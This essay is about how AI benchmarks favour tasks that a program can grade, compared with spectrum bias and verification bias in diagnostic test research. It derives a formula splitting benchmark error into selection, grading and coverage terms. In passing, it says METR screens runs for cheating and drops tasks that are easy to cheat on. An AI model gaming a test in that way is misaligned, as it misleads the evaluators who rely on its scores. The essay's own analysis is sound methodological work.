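# Correcting AI capability estimates for the bias toward verifiable tasks in benchmarks

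## Why AI benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers give the tasks to an AI model, score its output and publish the result, usually as the percentage it got right. Because the tasks and the scoring rule are the same for every model, the results can be compared between models and across years. AI companies quote them when they release a model, and people who forecast or regulate AI rely on them to judge how capable the technology has become.

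Most benchmarks contain only tasks that a computer program can mark. People also want AI to do a great deal of work that no program can mark, such as devising a legal strategy or planning research. Benchmark scores are therefore direct evidence only about the first kind of work, but readers often take them as evidence about both.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from the end of 2023, is typical. Its makers had subject experts write questions and try out one another's, to make sure the chemistry questions were hard even for a physicist. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost at about $100,000. But the questions are multiple-choice, so marking a model's answers only means comparing letters with a key, and nearly all the money is spent once, on writing the questions, however many models are scored.

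### What each kind of scoring needs

An automatic grader is the test suite, answer key or script that scores a benchmark attempt. A multiple-choice question needs only an answer key, but a coding task needs more. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the model has to rewrite an existing program from scratch. It gets the program's documentation and a copy that it can run on any number of inputs but cannot read. The new program has to reproduce the original's behaviour exactly. The grader therefore needs a list of test inputs, the original's output for each, and a way to compare text. Engineers prepare these once, and after that the score for an attempt does not depend on who runs the test.

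When a model advises a laboratory on which research direction to pursue, there is no stored answer to compare its advice with. Experienced researchers could judge the proposal, but they would need hours, would often disagree, and would have to start again with every new proposal. The laboratory could instead follow the advice and see what came of it, but that might take two years and would not show what the rejected directions would have yielded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives this same example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

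The rewritten program is a checkable task because a program or answer key can easily mark the result right or wrong. The research direction is a hard-to-check task because assessing the result takes expert judgement or the passage of time. The expert standard is what a competent human judge would require before accepting the work for use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, applied an expert standard when testing six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The output had to be as good as the organisation expects from an employee, and none of the models achieved this. Checkable tasks also have an expert standard; for example, a maintainer may reject code that passes every test.

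### Why designers choose checkable tasks

AI benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers largely because expert grading takes so long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating one model involves six independent runs on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but repairs, restarts and a search for cheating extend the work to a week or two. If an expert had to spend an hour judging each run, the grading would take about 1,000 hours, roughly half a working year, for each model.

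Tom Adamczewski, the engineer behind MirrorCode, sorts benchmarks by whether a conventional program, another language model, or people do the scoring. He said on Epoch AI's podcast that the first group is "basically all traditional benchmarks". When a benchmark had a thousand tasks, nobody could afford to have people grade them.

Automatic scoring is also fast and consistent. Anyone who has the benchmark can test a new model as soon as it is released. A program applies the same rule every time, but a panel of experts may change its standards over time, and then nobody can tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from more lenient judges.

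Benchmark developers favour checkable answers when they design a benchmark, when they collect tasks and when they revise it after publication. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) includes output that is "easy to grade" in the familiar recipe for reasoning benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, asks contributors for unsolved mathematics problems that are interesting and whose solutions a program can verify, and he concedes that these constraints are "somewhat unnatural". METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it mostly changed or dropped tasks with a confusing description, a scoring error or an easy way to cheat. These changes made the suite a better measuring instrument, but together they probably also made it slightly less like ordinary work, where confusing instructions are common.

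As models improve, the tasks that still challenge them get longer, and other costs are beginning to exceed the cost of grading. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two human experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, just to learn how long people need, would take at least 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. A few days of expert judging looks affordable by comparison, and some recent benchmarks do use human judges. They are still exceptions, and Burnham notes that benchmarks of any kind have rarely covered anything outside mathematics, science and coding.

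### Degrees of checkability, and why difficulty is something else

Many tasks fall between those that can be graded by comparing strings and those that depend on expert opinion, and Burnham describes several. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work from corporate law, consulting and investment banking, has a language model grade answers against a detailed list of points, such as whether an answer identifies the contract clause that a data breach violated. Each point is nearly checkable, but someone first had to decide that these points add up to good legal work. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, two judges mark every proof against a written scheme, which they amend when a contestant uses an argument nobody foresaw. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects from a freelancing site, human graders decide whether the client would probably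 have accepted the AI's work. Choosing a research direction is even harder to check, since competent judges might disagree about it however long they had.

None of this depends on how hard a task is to do. A proof may take decades to find and very little time to check. In 2026 an OpenAI model proved a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof by mid-November, but that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to confirm that a formal statement expresses the problem they had in mind, but they do not have to follow the steps of the proof. Epoch's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems relies on the same asymmetry, with problems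 that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check.

The reverse combination is just as common. Most adults can write a decent letter of condolence, and no program can mark one.

A benchmark can grow harder for years while containing only checkable tasks. MirrorCode's tasks range from rebuilding tiny utilities to rebuilding programs of about 100,000 lines. At the time of the podcast, the hardest task that AI could definitely do was to rebuild a converter for the text format Markdown, whose original had about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that an engineer without AI help would need several weeks to do this, but called his guess extremely speculative. The result is strong evidence about software with a precise specification, but it doesn't show whether the model could decide what software was worth building.

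### Training on what a program can mark

Checkability also matters when developers train a model. They first train it to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program assigns the score. The model makes several attempts at a task, the program marks each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable.

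A common version weights each attempt by how far it beat the average for that task:

weight of attempt *i* = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

*n* is the number of attempts, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* passes and 0 if it fails. If a model tries a programming problem eight times and passes twice, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update then makes the two successful attempts more likely and the six failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

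A training run repeats this over an enormous number of attempts, which is feasible because a program supplies *r*ᵢ within moments. To score a proposed research direction, a person would have to supply *r*ᵢ, hours or years later. Developers can replace the person with an AI judge, but the training then strengthens whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not it is good.

Checkable answers make a task easy to train on as well as easy to include in a benchmark. A benchmark of checkable tasks therefore samples the work that developers are best equipped to improve, even if they never look at the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. This finding is consistent with checkable tasks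 being easier to train on, but it doesn't separate that effect from the deliberate effort AI companies have made in those two fields.

How far the gains carry over to other work is an open question. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers some encouraging signs. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that companies are unlikely to have trained them on, and they do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results show that learning transfers, but in each case the new task also has a definite right answer.

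### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Much of the public discussion of AI progress relies on two summary measures, and both rest mainly on checkable tasks.

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For most tasks METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For each AI model it then fits a curve, which in simplified notation is:

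probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

In this formula, *t* is the human time for a task and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't cover everything a person could do in two hours, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can evaluate.

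In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder checkable tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The update also covers some tasks that call for judgement, where models are weaker.

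The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people. If the same factor held for the newest tasks, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also calculates that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

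The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. There were 41 of them in mid-2026, by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one from educational testing that allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

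*C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch estimates all three together from a table of models' benchmark scores. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. At 174, the equation gives about 91% and over 99%, so ARC-AGI scores no longer distinguish strong models.

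Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported that figure of 174 as a record for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Hong put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Individual scores change by a few points over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed the older GPT-6 Astra at 166, while the newsletter listed it at 169, probably because Epoch refits the whole scale as new results arrive.

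Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that every benchmark in the index needs scores between 0 and 1, which is why Epoch left out WebDev Arena. That benchmark ranks models by people's votes between rival web pages. The rule would allow a human-graded benchmark that reported percentages, but it excluded one of the few measures that depend on human judgement.

Scores on the component benchmarks correlate strongly, even across fields, and Epoch AI considers two explanations. A single general ability may produce the correlation, somewhat like IQ in people, in which case a high index would also be good evidence about hard-to-check work. Or companies may improve each field separately, for instance by buying training data for it, in which case a high index might be evidence only about the fields they chose. Correlations among the benchmarks cannot show which explanation is right, because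 the benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that are easy to score. This leaves open what a score on checkable tasks shows about other work, and how large an error it would be to assume that the score applies there unchanged.

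## How the choice of patients distorts a diagnostic test's measured accuracy

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. They evaluate a new diagnostic test on one group of patients, and doctors then use it on another. If the two groups differ, the study's accuracy figure can be badly wrong for the doctors' patients.

### Four measures of accuracy

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers compare its results with a reference standard, the best available procedure for deciding whether a patient has the disease. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett give biopsy, surgery, autopsy and long-term follow-up as examples in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. These procedures are often slow, expensive or risky, which is why doctors want a quicker test.

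Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, uses an invented screening study of 1,000 people in which the reference standard has settled everyone's diagnosis:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Negative test | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who test positive, here 80/100 or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative, 810/900 or 90%. A patient who has just received a result wants to know how likely it is to be right, which the predictive values measure. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease, 80/170 or 47%, and the negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who don't, 810/830 or 98%.

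Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were sick, the same test would flag 8 of them along with 99 of the 990 healthy people, and the positive predictive value would fall to 7%. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study that got this wrong. Its researchers fixed the proportion of abscesses at one third by enrolling two comparison patients for every case, giving 63 patients with a spinal abscess and 126 with spine pain but no abscess. A classic trio of symptoms occurred in five of the first group and one of the second, so they reported a positive predictive value of 5/6, or 83%, even though that figure depended on the ratio they had chosen.

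Sensitivity and specificity depend on which sick and which healthy people took part in the study, even though the first is calculated only among the sick and the second only among the healthy.

### Spectrum bias

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. One of the two main causes they found was that studies had included too narrow a range of patients, an error epidemiologists call spectrum bias. Almost any test can separate the plainly sick from the plainly healthy, so a test tried only on those two groups shows higher sensitivity and specificity than it will have in a clinic.

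Carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood, is the standard example of this distortion. According to Jaeschke and colleagues, the first study found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower levels in healthy people. The test seemed useful for diagnosing the cancer, or even screening for it. Later studies included patients with earlier cancers or other gut disorders, and the test's accuracy fell sharply. Doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and kept it only for monitoring patients already known to have the cancer.

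The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average:

sensitivity = sum over stages of (share of sick patients at that stage × sensitivity at that stage)

Suppose a test detects 97% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones. A study of advanced cancers alone will report a sensitivity of 97%. In a clinic where 70% of the cancers are early, the same test has a sensitivity of 0.3 × 97% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 64%.

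Specificity is likewise an average over the different conditions that people without the disease have instead. Kohn and colleagues illustrate this with a blood test for acute heart failure in patients who arrive at hospital short of breath. Of the 842 patients in the study who did not have acute heart failure, 72 had a chronic heart problem that also raises the test's reading. The specificity was 76% with these 72 patients included and would have been about 82% without them, but a doctor in an emergency department cannot leave such patients out.

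*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why borderline patients matter so much. Doctors diagnose many diseases when an underlying quantity, such as blood sugar, passes a threshold. Every measurement contains some error, and a small error can easily change the result for someone close to the threshold but rarely does for someone far from it. A study with few borderline patients therefore records few mistakes.

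They also give an invented example of what this could mean for a family doctor. A test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each in a study that compares patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's patients with a cough or sore throat has a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be correct according to the hospital figures, but only 50% according to the population figures. Half of the patients given antibiotics because of a positive result would then not need them. Correcting for how common the infection is doesn't remove this difference, because both calculations already assume one in ten.

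Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the name "spectrum effect" because a test's accuracy really varies between groups. The 97% figure is correct for the hospital patients and is wrong only when someone applies it to other people.

Researchers can also narrow the range of patients by dropping unclear results. Kohn and colleagues compare three studies of emergency doctors using ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. Two studies, with a total of 146 patients, enrolled whoever was convenient and may have left out ambiguous scans. Their sensitivity was 100% and their specificity was 95%. The third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the doctor to call every scan positive or negative. Its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity was 89%.

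### The measured size of these effects

To find out how much study design matters in practice, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) collected 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, each of which pooled studies of a single test. They compared studies that had a given weakness with studies of the same test that did not. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

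diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

For the table above this is (80 × 810) / (90 × 20), or 36. A useless test scores 1.

Rutjes and colleagues found that studies comparing severe cases with healthy people had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients. That estimate comes from only five studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so it can't establish even the direction of the effect on its own. The effect was also much larger for a blood test for bacterial infection than for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. There is firmer evidence in the earlier review whose findings they set out to check on new data. That review covered 218 test evaluations and found that odds ratios were 3.0 times as high, with an interval from 2.0 to 4.5, in studies that recruited the sick and the healthy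 separately.

A threefold increase in the odds ratio is large. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an odds ratio of 36. Tripling that ratio while specificity stays at 90% would raise the apparent sensitivity to 92%, so the test would seem to miss 8 in 100 sick people when it really misses 20.

Less obvious choices also raised the odds ratio. It was 1.5 times as high in studies that did not enrol patients consecutively, and 1.6 times as high in studies that collected their data retrospectively. A poor choice of patients usually raises a test's measured accuracy, but it can also lower it. Selecting patients because a doctor had referred them for the test halved the odds ratio. Rutjes and colleagues suspect that such studies miss the clearest cases, because obviously ill patients go straight to treatment or further investigation and obviously well patients are not referred.

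*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* also found consistent evidence that measured accuracy is affected by disease severity and by recruiting the sick and healthy separately, and that these effects are generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity. Researchers have known about these problems since the 1970s, but the problems persist. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* examined 308 studies that reviewers had rated with QUADAS or QUADAS-2, checklists for judging such research, and found that only 39% had a low risk of bias throughout.

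### Partial verification bias

A study that recruits the right patients can still produce a biased estimate of a test's accuracy if only some of them receive the reference standard. For example, doctors hesitate to order a biopsy for someone whose scan was clear. If researchers then calculate accuracy from only the patients who had a biopsy, the result has partial verification bias.

Alonzo illustrates the effect with the 1,000 people in the table. Suppose that all 170 people with a positive test receive the reference standard, but only one in ten of the 830 with a negative test do. The verified group contains all 80 true positives and all 90 false positives, but just 2 of the 20 false negatives (sick people the test missed) and 81 of the 810 true negatives (healthy people it correctly cleared). Leaving out most of the false negatives raises the measured sensitivity from 80% to 98% (80/82),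 and leaving out most of the true negatives lowers the measured specificity from 90% to 47% (81/171).

The predictive values are still 47% and 98%, since 80/170 verified people with a positive test have the disease and 81/83 with a negative test do not. They stay the same because each predictive value concerns people with a single test result, and the verified people with that result are typical of the rest.

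Kohn and colleagues found an extreme case in a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. All 1,366 children in the study had had their appendix removed, and surgeons had rarely operated on a child without this pain. The pain appeared useless as a sign, since 96% of the children with appendicitis had it and so did 95% of those without. Because of how the children were selected, the study could not show how well the pain distinguishes children with appendicitis from the many others who come to hospital with a stomach ache.

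The bias can also affect whether a screening test looks worth using. *Verification bias*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, cites a meta-analysis of a stool test for bowel cancer. The test's pooled sensitivity was 70% in studies with the bias and 36% in studies without it.

Rutjes and colleagues found that partial verification had almost no effect, a factor of 1.1, but their measure, the odds ratio, may have hidden the effect. In the example of 1,000 people, the odds ratio among verified patients is (80 × 81) / (90 × 2) = 36, the same as among all 1,000, because the rise in sensitivity and the fall in specificity cancel out.

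### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a way to correct this bias. The bias does not change the predictive values, so the verified patients still show how common the disease is among people with each test result. The full records show how many people had each result. Combining the two gives the corrected sensitivity and specificity.

Write T+ and T− for a positive and a negative test, and D+ for having the disease. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive test given disease:

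P(T+ | D+) = P(T+ and D+) / P(D+)

Everyone with the disease has either a positive or a negative test, so the denominator splits in two. Bayes' rule then rewrites each part as the disease rate within a test result multiplied by how common that result is:

P(T+ | D+) = P(D+ | T+) P(T+) / [P(D+ | T+) P(T+) + P(D+ | T−) P(T−)]

P(T+) and P(T−) come from everyone who took the test. P(D+ | T+) and P(D+ | T−) are unknown for the whole group, so the method substitutes the rates among verified patients. This assumes that, among people with the same test result, verified and unverified patients have the same disease rate. The method calculates specificity the same way, using healthy patients instead of sick ones.

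Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, apply the method to an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients scanned, 100 have an abnormal result and 400 a normal one. Doctors urge the patients with abnormal results to have a biopsy, and 75 agree. Only 40 of those with normal results have one.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
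|---|---|---|
| All patients scanned | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Biopsy found no cancer | 25 | 35 |
| Cancer rate among those biopsied | 66.7% | 12.5% |
| Estimated cancers among all scanned | 66.7 | 50 |
| Estimated cancer-free among all scanned | 33.3 | 350 |

The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35/60, or 58%. The correction multiplies the cancer rate for each scan result by the number of people with that result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans (two thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (12.5%). The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350/383, or 91%. Using only biopsied patients therefore made the scan look much better at detecting cancer, and much more prone to false alarms, than it is.

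Weighting is another way to do the same calculation. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 had a biopsy, so each of those 40 counts as ten people, and the five cancers found among them count as 50.

The corrected sensitivity therefore depends heavily on those five patients. If the biopsies had found two cancers among the 40 patients instead of five, it would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers point out that a rate of 5 in 40 has a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 27%, so chance alone could easily produce such differences. They found the same weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case among its 435 participants would have reduced that to 70%. By contrast, in a heart study that had found 32 missed cases, adding or removing seven or eight of them changed the corrected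 sensitivity by only about three percentage points.

### When doctors also go by other signs

The correction assumes that the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans were typical of all 400. Doctors would probably have chosen them for a reason. Suppose that 60 of the 400 had a lump that the doctor could feel, that 30 of these 60 had a biopsy, and that the biopsies found all five cancers in this group. Of the 340 patients without a lump, 10 had a biopsy, and none of those 10 had cancer.

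If the doctors recorded who had a lump, researchers can apply the correction separately to each group. They would estimate 60 × 5/30, or 10, missed cancers among patients with a lump and none among the rest. The sensitivity is then 67/77, or 87%, where the simple correction gave 57%. If nobody recorded the lumps, the researchers would report 57% and could not tell from their data that it was wrong. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the predictive values are no longer reliable either. Among the biopsied patients with a normal scan, 35/40, or 88%, were free of cancer, but the separate calculation gives 390/400, or 98%, for all patients with a normal scan.

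Something similar may have happened in a real study that Alonzo reanalyses. Doctors gave 487 emergency patients with chest pain a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain. The correction lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%. Only 28 of the 407 patients with a negative scan went on to the reference standard, an X-ray of the coronary arteries, and 15 of the 28 had coronary disease, so the correction assumes that more than half of all 407 had it. It seems more likely that the doctors picked those 28 because something else about them was worrying, in which case 24% is too low.

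Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, show how much the assumption matters in another set of heart patients. Of 2,688 people who had a different kind of heart scan, 471 had their diagnosis verified. Using only those 471 gives a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14%. The Begg and Greenes correction gives 82% and 59%. A model that allows the decision to verify to depend on the disease itself, as it would if doctors responded to unrecorded symptoms, gives 71% and 64%. The uncorrected figures are clearly misleading, but choosing between the other two pairs depends on what one believes about how doctors decided whom to verify. More elaborate techniques, such as multiple imputation, which fills in the missing diagnoses repeatedly, still require an assumption about those decisions.

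Researchers can avoid the difficulty by planning for it. Catalog of Bias recommends giving the reference standard to a random sample of participants. If researchers choose at random which people with a negative result have a biopsy, lumps and other worrying signs cannot influence the choice, and the assumption holds by design.

### When the reference standard is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reference standard is always right. In practice it is sometimes wrong, and its errors distort a test's measured accuracy even if the study includes the right patients and verifies every one of them.

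Kohn and colleagues give an example from whooping cough. The traditional reference standard is to culture the bacteria from a patient's sample, but this often fails in people who are infected. In a study of 212 patients with a severe cough, researchers combined several methods and concluded that 27 had whooping cough. The culture had found only 8 of them. A newer genetic test found 10, including 5 of those 8. Measured against the culture, the genetic test has a sensitivity of 5/8, or 62.5%, and the other five infections it found count as false positives. Its real sensitivity is 10/27, or 37%.

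The direction of the error depends on whether the test and the reference standard tend to fail on the same patients. They often do, because mild or early disease is hard for both to detect. Patients whom both miss count as correctly cleared, so the test appears more accurate than it is. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the reference standard's mistakes count as errors by the test, which then appears less accurate than it is.

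A test also looks more accurate when the person applying the reference standard already knows the test result, because the two judgements are no longer independent. This was the other main problem that Ransohoff and Feinstein identified in 1978. Jaeschke and colleagues observe that once doctors have seen a nodule on a detailed scan, they also see it on the chest X-ray where they had missed it. Keeping the assessor unaware of the test result prevents this bias.

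An inaccurate reference standard is harder to deal with. Verifying more patients doesn't help, because the extra diagnoses come from the same flawed procedure.

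## The same error in benchmark scores, written as a formula

Researchers evaluate an AI system much as they evaluate a diagnostic test. They try it on a sample of cases, use a procedure to decide which results are right, and publish a figure that other people apply to different cases. The tasks correspond to the patients, and the automatic grader corresponds to the reference standard.

| In medicine | In AI evaluation |
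|---|---|
| Diagnostic test | AI system |
| Patients in the study | Tasks in the benchmark |
| Patients in the clinic | Target task population |
| Reference standard | Automatic grader |
| Measured accuracy | Benchmark score |

The target task population is the full set of tasks that a capability claim covers, along with how often each task occurs. For example, it might be all the work that a law firm's junior staff did last year.

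A diagnostic test has both a sensitivity and a specificity because some patients are sick and others are healthy. Tasks don't divide this way, so a benchmark usually reports a single success rate. Like the sensitivity of the blood test for bowel cancer, that rate is an average over different kinds of cases, so it changes with the mix.

When researchers study a grader instead of a model, the grader becomes the test and a human reviewer supplies the reference standard. The same is true of any tool that screens benchmark tasks for faults. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a software benchmark for less common programming languages, reports a human audit of 65 candidate tasks. The benchmark's quality check had flagged 49 of the 51 tasks that the auditors found faulty (96% sensitivity) but had cleared only 7 of the 14 they found acceptable (50% specificity). These figures measure the accuracy of the quality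 check, not how well any AI model writes code. The auditors often disagreed at first, so the reference standard was itself uncertain.

### Deriving the gap

Five quantities are enough to describe the error. The example values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | Share of benchmark tasks that the grader passes | 80% |
| *E* | Share of the same tasks on which the work meets the expert standard | 60% |
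| *K* | Share of all checkable tasks in the target population on which the work would meet the expert standard | 60% |
| *H* | The same share for hard-to-check tasks | 40% |
| *c* | Share of the target population that is checkable | 30% |

True success across the target population, *T*, is the average of *K* and *H*, weighted by how common each kind of task is:

*T* = *cK* + (1 − *c*)*H*

The benchmark's error is *B* − *T*, and it takes three steps to get from one to the other. Going from *B* to *E* replaces the grader with the expert standard but keeps the same tasks. Going from *E* to *K* extends the result from the benchmark's tasks to all checkable tasks. Going from *K* to *T* brings in the hard-to-check tasks, and this difference simplifies:

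*K* − *T* = *K* − *cK* − (1 − *c*)*H* = (1 − *c*)(*K* − *H*)

Adding the steps together gives the whole error:

*B* − *T* = (*E* − *K*) + (*B* − *E*) + (1 − *c*)(*K* − *H*)

*E* − *K* is the selection error, which comes from choosing an unrepresentative set of checkable tasks. *B* − *E* is the grading error. The remaining term is the coverage error, which comes from leaving out hard-to-check tasks. It equals those tasks' share of the work multiplied by the difference in success between checkable and hard-to-check tasks.

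In the example, true success is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%, or 46%, so the benchmark score of 80% is 34 points too high. Selection error is zero because the benchmark's tasks are typical of checkable work (*E* and *K* are both 60%). Grading error accounts for 20 points and coverage error for 0.7 × 20, or 14. A perfect grader would lower the score to 60%, still 14 points too high.

The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever the numbers are, but it is hard to apply because a benchmark normally publishes only *B*. An evaluator could also divide the total differently by measuring grading error across all checkable tasks instead of on the benchmark's own. This might move points between grading and selection but would leave the sum unchanged. Measuring it on the benchmark's own tasks is more practical, because those are the tasks with attempts that experts can review.

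### Grading errors that partly cancel

A grader can pass bad work or reject good work, and the grading error is the percentage of attempts wrongly passed minus the percentage wrongly rejected. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 60 meet the expert standard, and the grader passes 55 of those 60 and 25 of the 40 bad ones. The score is 80% instead of 60%, a grading error of 20 points, but the grader made 30 wrong decisions because the 5 good attempts it rejected offset 5 of the 25 bad ones it passed.

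With the grader as the test, its sensitivity is the share of good attempts it passes and its specificity is the share of bad attempts it rejects. The grading error is then:

*B* − *E* = (1 − *E*)(1 − specificity) − *E*(1 − sensitivity)

The same grader can therefore overrate one model and underrate another. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. A weak model that does acceptable work on 20% of tasks scores 34%, which is 14 points too high. A strong model that does acceptable work on 90% scores 83%, which is 7 points too low. The real difference between them is 70 points, but the benchmark shows 49. This assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, which may well be false. A strong model's mistakes could be harder to spot, just as early cancers are.

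### Why scores can also be too low

Critics of benchmarks usually expect scores to overstate capability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring creates a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks and away from messy real work. Coverage error is probably positive more often than negative, but each of the three terms can be negative.

Selection error is often negative because designers look for tasks that current models fail. Suppose a model can do 700 of 1,000 checkable tasks that are typical of the target population, and designers keep the 300 it failed and 100 of the others. With a perfect grader, the model scores 25% on the finished benchmark, 45 points below its 70% success rate on checkable work in general. This selection resembles partial verification bias, in which doctors tend to verify positive test results, except that benchmark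 designers tend to keep the failures.

Benchmarks often filter tasks for both difficulty and checkability. *SkillGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an automatic screen that removed candidate tasks if they were too easy or unlikely to allow stable verification. People then inspected 678 candidates and kept 187. Removing easy tasks lowers scores, while removing tasks that are awkward to verify may raise them, so the net effect is hard to predict. The choice of screening model also affects scores. *Longtail-SWE* used Qwen 3.8 27B to select for difficulty and warns that this may have biased that model's score. Other models fail on different tasks, so the selection would probably lower their scores less, which would make comparisons between models unfair.

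Selection can also make a benchmark too easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, an American school mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so results on them would not predict how a model performs with larger numbers. Only 7.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used purely random sampling to select tasks, and 12.3% used only readily available datasets. There is no statistical reason to assume that selection error is zero for the latter group or for most of the remaining benchmarks.

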